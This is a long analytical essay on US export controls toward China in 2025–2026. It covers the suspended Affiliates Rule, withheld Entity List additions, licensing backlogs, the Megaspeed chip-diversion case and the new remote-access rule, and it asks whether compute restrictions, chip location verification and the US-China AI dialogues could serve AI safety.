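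The Affiliates Rule replaced this process with an ownership test. It covers any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. In an example from National Law Review (2026), one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 20 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to the firm. If that firm owned 60 percent of a factory in Malaysia, they would apply to the factory as well.

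The rule is based on ownership, not control. If the second company sold one percentage point of its stake, the listed owners' combined share would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer cover the firm, even if those two owners still chose its whole board. The Democratic senators who complained about the suspension in November 2025 had this kind of restructuring in mind.

An exporter that knows a listed party holds a stake, but cannot tell how large it is, must resolve the uncertainty, get a licence or find an exemption before shipping. Large companies are already used to checking ownership this way, because the Treasury Department applies a similar 50 percent test under its financial sanctions. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) said "many thousands" of foreign entities were newly restricted.

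The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it under the Busan truce. The suspension currently runs until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring noted that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension. BIS probably would have considered them if it had paused the rule to improve it. Meanwhile, BIS has gone back to naming subsidiaries one by one, though it named none for most of the truce.

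### Measures the administration held back

The restraint began before Busan. Ahead of the London talks in June 2025, officials were debating how to time a draft rule on subsidiaries of listed firms and possible sanctions on Chinese technology giants so as not to disrupt negotiations, according to Transport Topics.

On 28 July 2025, as talks were due to resume in Stockholm, the Financial Times reported a wider freeze. According to eight people, BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves on China (summarised in OODA Loop, *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*). The reported aims were to protect the talks and help Trump get a meeting with Xi. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Free Malaysia Today, *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal*, 2025).

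Other signs from that summer were consistent with the report. The administration's AI plan called for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment saw no action on chipmaking equipment. He attributed the hesitation to fear of reigniting the trade war, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher*. The administration had also promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's 2025 cap on chip sales to most countries. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that by late July officials were debating whether to drop the replacement.

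But BIS issued the Affiliates Rule two months after the reported freeze and was still adding companies to the Entity List in October. If there was a freeze in 2025, it was partial, and officials could lift it between meetings.

CSIS found that the pause became much more general after Busan, and Reuters reported the details in June 2026 in an article carried by The Straits Times. In 2025, a committee of several departments had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not published the additions. They included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Other companies due to be listed had supplied Russian drones that crashed or landed in Poland. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions.

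These people were anonymous, and BIS replied only that it used its many tools "on a daily basis". But the gap itself is a matter of public record. BIS added no company from any country between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, and by June 2026 this was already the longest gap in more than a decade.

Leaving lesser-known companies off the list may do more harm than leaving off DeepSeek. American suppliers have heard of DeepSeek and can take care, but without the list they may not know that a small trading firm sells parts for Russian drones.

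Beijing made no identifiable concession in return for this restraint, though it did notice. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the reported delay "a positive signal". A withheld listing is a poor bargaining chip because the United States can hardly demand a concession for a measure it has never announced, and China can treat each month without a listing as normal.

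The pause also reached BIS's work on imports. One of its offices can restrict Chinese technology that might threaten American communications or data. The office's director resigned in January 2026 after senior officials pressed her to leave, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*. The office had announced no new rules for a year, despite progress on several investigations, and a promised rule on Chinese trucks and buses had not appeared. A senior Commerce official said the office would continue to address security risks.

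Some work continued. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the recipient was. National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) traces the need for a reminder to BIS's statement a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which some companies seem to have taken as a broader relaxation. The guidance ruled out that reading but only restated a requirement from 2023.

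### Penalties for old violations

The government also kept punishing American companies. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence, which makes chip-design software, would plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, during the truce, BIS settled with the toolmaker Applied Materials for about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

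Both cases concerned sales the companies made before Trump returned to office. Enforcement had not collapsed, since large fines give other exporters a good reason to obey the rules. But a fine on Cadence does not harm China the way a new Entity List entry does, so the penalties are weak evidence of whether the administration would confront Beijing.

### Lost staff and slow licences

BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and was taking 76 days to handle an application, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives an average of 62 days for 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

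Exporters report much longer waits. When CSIS surveyed American technology companies in March 2026, 56 percent said their reviews took more than 180 days on average and 33 percent said more than 300. More than half had lost business because of delays, and 42 percent had over $10 million in exports waiting for a decision.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* acknowledges that only 31 companies gave substantive answers and that nobody could check what they reported. Fifty-six percent of 31 is about 17 companies. Even if CSIS had drawn the 31 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just under 40 percent to a little over 70. Companies with a grievance were probably also more likely to reply. The official average includes many routine cases and may leave out applications still waiting for a decision, which helps explain why it differs from the companies'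 answers.

The US-China Business Council, a trade group, ran its own survey in July and also got 31 respondents. *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China* (USCBC 2026) reports that 71 percent had met delays on licences for China and 31 percent had applications that had been pending for one to two years. Only 30 percent thought that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies. The council's members want to sell to China, so they are hardly neutral, but BIS needs their cooperation.

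Slow licensing is weak evidence of softness towards China. A company cannot ship while it waits for a licence, so a delay temporarily works like a stricter control. CSIS could not separate applications for China from those for allied countries, and if both are slow, a wish to please Beijing does not explain the delays.

A decision in April 2026 suggests that BIS really is short of capacity. It gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied places until 31 December to apply for a special approved status, more than eight months after the original deadline. According to S&P Global, BIS said it needed more time to process applications. China had little at stake in the decision, so there is no obvious reason to doubt that explanation.

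The likely cause of the missing Entity List additions, by contrast, is a lack of will. The committee had already approved the companies, and the Commerce Department had only to publish a notice. Losing a fifth of its licensing officers would not prevent BIS from doing that.

A third cause is the way Kessler runs the agency. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that he tells chip companies that complain about delays to call him. A White House spokesman defended BIS's "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. If one official handles so many cases himself, a backlog may reflect only his limited time.

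The government's will to enforce the controls and its capacity to do so also become harder to separate over time. Some of the people who worked on China left BIS under pressure, and that pressure was a policy choice. A president can end a freeze quickly, but it takes years to train people who know how Chinese buyers disguise themselves.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, bought Nvidia chips, put them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and rented the computing power to Chinese companies. It became the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

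American authorities suspect that Megaspeed also sent restricted chips on to China. The company denies it and says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no violation. None of the three had publicly confirmed that account when IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* (2026) appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation. |
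| May–June 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. |
| Autumn 2025 | White House and intelligence officials begin to press Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act, according to Axios. |
| May 2026 | Lutnick receives a memorandum on the security concerns, shortly before Trump visits China, according to Axios. |
| 13 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains on television that Megaspeed is still not on the Entity List. |
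| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and associated companies. |

Axios's anonymous sources said that Lutnick had resisted the listing because it could escalate trade tensions with China. The Commerce Department flatly denied one conversation they described. Bessent spoke on the record, though he was criticising a rival. He said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative's office had all favoured the listing and that Commerce "has the pen", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

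The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Trump then suggested the same motive himself, saying Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Justice Department was by then leading a criminal investigation, which can be a respectable reason to wait, but the president pointed to the relationship with Beijing. His remark is the best public evidence that the truce delayed an enforcement decision. It is less clear how much the delay mattered, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing.

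The listing was BIS's first in about thirteen months. It covered companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. BIS added no companies in China itself, and DeepSeek and CXMT stayed off the list. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, BIS would not have needed to name any company that Megaspeed majority-owned.

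Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, thought the listing would have almost no effect, because BIS had left out a designation that extends an Entity List entry to foreign-made goods, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware disagreed in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, pointing out that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips wherever they come from. Megaspeed therefore needs a licence for them anyway, and BIS will presumably refuse it because of the listing. On this argument, the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

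### What the remote-access rule requires

The remote-access rule is the best evidence that the truce has not stopped the United States from acting on export controls. BIS made the rule public on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies already could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but until then they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies from China or about twenty other places, most of them under American arms embargoes.

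"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832, and the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure, along with figures for newer products.

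| Nvidia product | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit applies to the computing power that the restricted companies get, regardless of the data centre's total size, and it adds up their use across sites that work as one system. The AI Diffusion Rule had let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new limit "notably low".

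A seller has to ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about the Chinese customers, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This test is in one way wider than the Affiliates Rule, which looks only at ownership. BIS has in effect restored ownership checks for AI chips while suspending them for everything else.

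A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to almost anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up with prohibited users. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports to BIS every month.

The rule has gaps. It exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for systems that recommend products or content, which helps Chinese shopping and video companies. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power there.

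Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) interprets this as openness to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider or what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending after 90 days. BIS used the same case-by-case standard in January 2026 to open the way for H200 sales to China, so the standard alone commits it to very little.

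The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. That bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

BIS, however, claims that part of the ban is old, because a 2023 control already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If BIS is right, companies violated this control for about three years while BIS did little to correct them. A company facing a penalty has a good argument to take to court if BIS is wrong.

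### Resolve or a reaction to scandal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seemed anxious to disown the rule, even though it carries Kessler's name. In its press release, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, former Commerce official Christopher Padilla called this unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination between agencies had broken down.

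Trump did not settle the argument between his officials. He told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do". He could not say that either was wrong or right (Horsley, 2026, *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*).

The timing suggests that the administration was reacting to events. The midterm elections were on 3 November. Jensen Huang resigned the following week amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, which made Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed front-page news. Lawmakers began to demand explanations from the Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes global attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight as context for the rule. An administration in that position would want to publish a strict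 rule.

The rule runs to 132 pages and covers data centres, chip foundries and the repeal of an older rule, which is too much to draft in a week. Morrison Foerster says that people in the field had expected some of the changes. Most of the text probably existed before the scandal, which then gave the rule's supporters the chance to release it. The administration also released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. If officials had cared only about avoiding offence, they would have waited a week.

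So the scandal seems to explain when the rule was issued better than what it says. That is only slight comfort to those who want firm controls, because the officials who wanted the rule could not get it issued while relations were calm and nobody was paying attention. Bessent, whose department wrote it, had treated the H20 restriction as something to bargain with, and he might be willing to trade this rule too.

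BIS's licensing decisions will be more informative than the rule itself. The deadline of 17 February falls more than five weeks after the truce expires and three weeks after China's suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs out, so BIS can see what Beijing offers before deciding. If BIS refuses large Chinese users, or tightly caps their computing power, during talks on another extension, it will have given something up to enforce the rule. If it approves most applications within days of a new deal, the rule will look like a bargaining control, even if it wasn't intended as one. Approvals with strict conditions, on a timetable unrelated to the talks, would be consistent with ordinary licensing.

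BIS might also decide nothing by February and let the data centres carry on. The delay could be unintentional, because BIS is short of staff, but outsiders could check this by comparing how it handles other applications. Malaysian and Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers now need licences too. If BIS handles their applications promptly and leaves only those involving Chinese users undecided, the staff shortage is not the reason.

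BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Singapore's police say the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though they are investigating Megaspeed. Washington would have to decide whether to penalise a friendly government over a rule that the US Commerce Department was reluctant to sign.

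The Entity List is a simpler check on enforcement that does not depend on staffing. By the end of 2025, the committee had approved more than 100 companies for addition to the list, and BIS could publish their names on any working day.

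## Whether compute restrictions can serve as a lever for AI safety

The remote-access rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, as well as which chips they can buy. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI had argued for years that governments should monitor and control compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. They worry that AI could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and they see chips as one of the few things a government can control before a dangerous system exists. A government that has traded its chip controls for minerals or soybeans may no longer be able to use them to reduce these risks.

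Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave the standard account of why governments can use compute to regulate AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Governments can withhold chips, unlike public algorithms, which anyone can copy. They can also count chips and measure their performance. Very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the best ones and depends on ASML's machines.

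The same paper listed weaknesses of compute restrictions. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, so a fixed limit restrains them less each year. Some dangerous models, such as specialised tools for biology, may need little compute. A government that controls chips could also abuse that power.

AI companies now propose their own limits, and not all of them are based on compute. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considered a legal cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He preferred to bar companies from training or releasing models above a certain capability level without matching safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. That rule would address the danger more directly, but capability is hard to measure. OpenAI suggested tracking how accurately a model predicts the next piece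 of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this figure differently, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. Two governments that distrust each other would find it easier to agree on a number of chips than on a measure of capability.

### Slowing a rival to gain time

Amodei wants to use chip controls to gain time. In a September 2026 essay, he argued that the AI industry should slow down and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese government's reply was hostile (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, Amodei backed three bills to tighten export restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

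Amodei links the two because a company that pauses loses ground. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and safety, a delay he called "very substantial". He estimates that only a few months usually separate the top American developers, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about 23 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a twelve-month one.

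Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. If each wait delayed a company by the full 90 days, two of them would use up a six-month lead. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working, but the calculation shows why he doesn't want China to get more chips while American companies wait.

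To use compute restrictions for AI safety, the United States needs to be able to keep them in place for years. The people who have to believe the restrictions will last are mostly American, not Chinese, because an American company has less reason to slow down if it expects Washington to let its Chinese rivals buy better chips within months.

A longer lead also improves safety only if someone uses it for that. Export controls don't require American companies to spend the extra months on testing, and the Trump administration doesn't want to require it. Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different safety argument,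 that the American lead is itself the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. His argument is a reason to develop AI faster. Chinese officials who hear both arguments can reasonably suspect that safety is a pretext for staying ahead, and Amodei has his own interest in restricting Anthropic's competitors.

### Offering chips in return for safety commitments

A government can also withhold chips now so that it can offer them later. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare article by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a version of this. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Countries that joined would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and stop outsiders from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips. O'Keefe had in mind a group led by the United States and its allies,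 but the same logic would apply to an offer to China.

The United States has already attached conditions to compute in dealings with friendlier countries, but it has not asked for AI safety measures in return. Rhodium Group described a 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates that was supposed to include security requirements for AI data centres, aimed at shutting out Chinese suppliers.

Offering chips in exchange for safety commitments requires a kind of credibility that simply denying them doesn't. China would have to believe that the chips will come if it accepts the safety terms and stop coming if it breaks them, which is the problem of assurance again. The United States must also still have something to offer. Once it has traded access to a chip for soybeans or minerals, it can't offer the same chip again for safety, because China has no reason to make a second concession for it.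 This applies to the H20 and H200 even if Beijing is right that it never bargained for the H20, because the United States approved both chips without any condition on how Chinese companies develop AI, and adding one now would look like a new demand.

Washington could still withdraw permission for future sales and offer to restore it, since data centres need new chips every few years. But if Chinese officials think they made concessions in a trade deal to get access, they will see the withdrawal as a broken promise. Washington would regain leverage for safety but damage its reputation for keeping bargains, which a safety agreement would depend on.

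For chip restrictions to work as a lever, China must also want the chips. Its government rationed the H200, and Rhodium Group notes that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred Chinese data centres from installing the H20. Chinese companies want the chips far more than their government does, but any safety commitments would have to come from the government.

Rented compute might suit this kind of exchange better than chips. A buyer that has received 10,000 chips can break its promises and keep the chips, whereas the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a tenant within hours. BIS could write safety conditions into the licences that the remote-access rule requires. For example, it could renew a Chinese developer's access each month as long as the developer tests its models for particular dangers and reports serious failures. But Beijing might well refuse to let an American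 agency supervise its companies in this way.

### Checking where chips are and what they do

If the two governments ever agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether those records could have produced the fingerprints. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, because otherwise a government could train a forbidden model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

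*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verifying compliance, so nobody needs to rely on a single one. Some use security features inside the chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The approaches still need research and engineering before governments could depend on them.

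Location checks are the part closest to use. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described the main technique in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes.

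If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,800 kilometres away, so the chip isn't in China. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because signals can't travel faster than light.

The method gives only a maximum distance and can't reliably tell one building from another in the same city. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken, or in a box. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can respond for it from anywhere. The method won't cover Chinese-made chips unless China agrees.

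More seriously for safety, location checks can't show what a chip is used for or who is using it. A chip in Malaysia passes whether it is sorting photographs or training a dangerous model, and whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The checks can catch smuggling, but they can't enforce the remote-access rule.

By mid-2025, according to Rhodium Group, support in Congress was moving from tracking devices towards regular on-site audits, which David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, preferred. Inspectors can examine disconnected chips and read serial numbers, but only on the day of the visit and with the host's permission. Megaspeed says inspectors found nothing wrong at its data centres, but American suspicions remained.

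Verification, unlike denial or bargaining, requires both governments to trust that the measurements are honest and that the other side will use them only for the agreement. The United States has made this trust harder to build by developing verification tools to enforce its export controls. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, they cited American proposals for tracking functions in exported chips. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept such a function as a neutral tool for a safety agreement if it is first used to catch smugglers.

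### Where China's compute comes from

Compute restrictions can't serve as a lever for AI safety if China can get enough compute elsewhere, and forecasts appear to disagree about how close it is to doing so. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21 percent from 34 percent a year earlier, according to The Korea Times. Yet the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reported.

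Both can be right, because they measure different things. TrendForce counts sales inside China, which exclude servers that ByteDance rents in Malaysia and may exclude smuggled chips. By a rough calculation, renting and smuggling would supply about 40 percent of China's advanced compute. If the remaining 60 percent divided in the same way as the 2026 server market, Chinese chips would supply about 47 percent of the total.

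| Source of China's advanced compute | Approximate share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 33% | Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027 |
| Smuggled chips | 7% | Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027 |
| Chinese chips in China | 47% | 79% of the remaining 60% |
| Other foreign chips in China | 13% | 21% of the remaining 60% |

These shares are only illustrative, because they combine one year's sales with a forecast for all compute a year later, and China still uses many Nvidia chips that it bought before the rules tightened. Chinese chips are also generally weaker than Nvidia's best, so if TrendForce's share is of servers or money, Chinese suppliers probably provide less than 47 percent of the computing power.

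Chinese suppliers' market share can also rise without their selling more chips. By TrendForce's figures, they sold 66 of every 100 units in 2025, and foreign suppliers sold the other 34. If foreign sales halved to 17 and Chinese sales stayed at 66, the Chinese share would rise to about 80 percent. Chinese suppliers have made progress, but market share alone is not enough to measure it.

The table also suggests how much leverage remains. If the United States completely stopped both overseas renting and smuggling, China would lose about 40 percent of the expected total. To replace that, Chinese chipmakers would have to increase their contribution by more than four-fifths, from 47 to 87 percent of the total. They could do that eventually. But American enforcement is unlikely to be close to complete, and the forecast predates the remote-access rule, so some of the loss may already be under way.

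How fast China can replace foreign compute depends on its factories. According to Rhodium Group, internal US government assessments put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend AI chips, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more. The higher figures included chips whose main component Huawei had obtained from TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms. Nvidia shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year, about five times the higher estimate for Huawei. China had also stockpiled the fast memory that AI chips need, but that helps only until the stock runs out.

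Those figures are more than a year old, and Chinese output has probably grown since. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, but he was defending a policy of selling China the H200. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks China is making real progress towards a domestic supply chain and that Beijing is growing more confident.

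The controls on chipmaking equipment largely determine how long the controls on chips will matter. Selling or withholding Nvidia chips gives Washington leverage only as long as Chinese factories can't make enough good chips of their own. If Washington traded away the equipment controls, it would eventually lose its leverage over China's compute, and with it the safety uses that depend on that leverage. Rhodium Group expected the administration to keep the equipment controls even while selling more chips, partly because Nvidia would rather not face a stronger Huawei.

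### Why a lead in chips gives only a small lead in models

China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. If Amodei is right, China's best models are at most about a year behind, after four years of American restrictions. One explanation is that compute matters less than its advocates think. DeepSeek surprised American investors in early 2025 with a globally competitive model, though it had trained it on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy.

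Copying is another way around compute restrictions, and chip controls don't prevent it. The White House has accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A company that learns from a rival's finished model doesn't need all the compute the rival used to work out how to build it.

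The gap might also be smaller, or reversed, if China had been free to buy chips throughout. Because nobody can observe that case, it is hard to say how many months the controls have added to the American lead, which policymakers need to know if they are using the controls to buy time.

Compute may matter more as AI does more of the work of developing AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. When AI does the research, a company's pace depends partly on how many copies of the model it can run at once, and its chips limit that number. Compute limits would then slow a rival more than they do today, but they would also give it a stronger reason to evade them.

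### What happened when governments discussed safety

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides described the talks politely, but they produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Chinese officials reportedly made removal of the chip controls a condition for progress on safety. This was in effect the kind of exchange that O'Keefe would propose two months later, but on terms the Biden administration had already rejected.

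The link did not prevent every agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, even though Xi regularly complained to Biden about the chip controls. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until May 2026, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A change of president and a trade war are at least as likely to explain the gap as the dispute over chips.

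By the spring of 2026 both governments had a new reason to talk. American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would work to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

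The dialogue began in New York in September, between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said nobody raised export controls in those talks. At the Washington summit that followed, the two presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

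An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, breaking into sensitive American or Chinese systems. Without a channel, neither government could easily convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. But a channel needs details, and the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who will answer at each end.

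Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar concerns. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed aims for November that included a common classification of AI risks and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. The aims also included involving more countries in AI governance, but not obtaining chips.

### The November meetings

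BIS published the next round of restrictions, the remote-access rule, on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the safety talks.

After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he also said he expected no change in American policy on Nvidia's exports, so there is no sign that the United States loosened chip controls in exchange for the agreement.

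It isn't clear how much the two leaders agreed on. VOA didn't find the understanding in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the ministry didn't mention limits on military systems. Neither government explained what a human has to do. Bessent's wording would cover both a commander who approves a whole operation in advance and one who confirms each strike.

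The two governments scheduled the separate dialogue between officials for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It remains unclear whether it took place that day or what resulted. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Agreement on testing methods, or on the definition of an incident, would be more useful than the Shenzhen understanding because officials on each side could check whether the other was complying.

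### The case for keeping chips out of safety talks

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in May 2026 that leaving chips to other meetings might improve the atmosphere. There is some evidence for his view. Chinese officials tied the 2024 talks to chip controls, and those talks produced little. The 2026 talks left chip controls out and produced an incident channel. But two rounds are a small sample, and AI had become far more capable and alarming between them.

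A better argument is that neither country should need concessions in return for measures that protect it. China gains as much as the United States from a warning that an AI system has escaped control. If Washington offered chips for such a warning, Beijing would learn that it can trade cooperation on safety for concessions, and it might hold back next time to see what it could get. Critics of the mineral deals fear that those deals create the same incentive.

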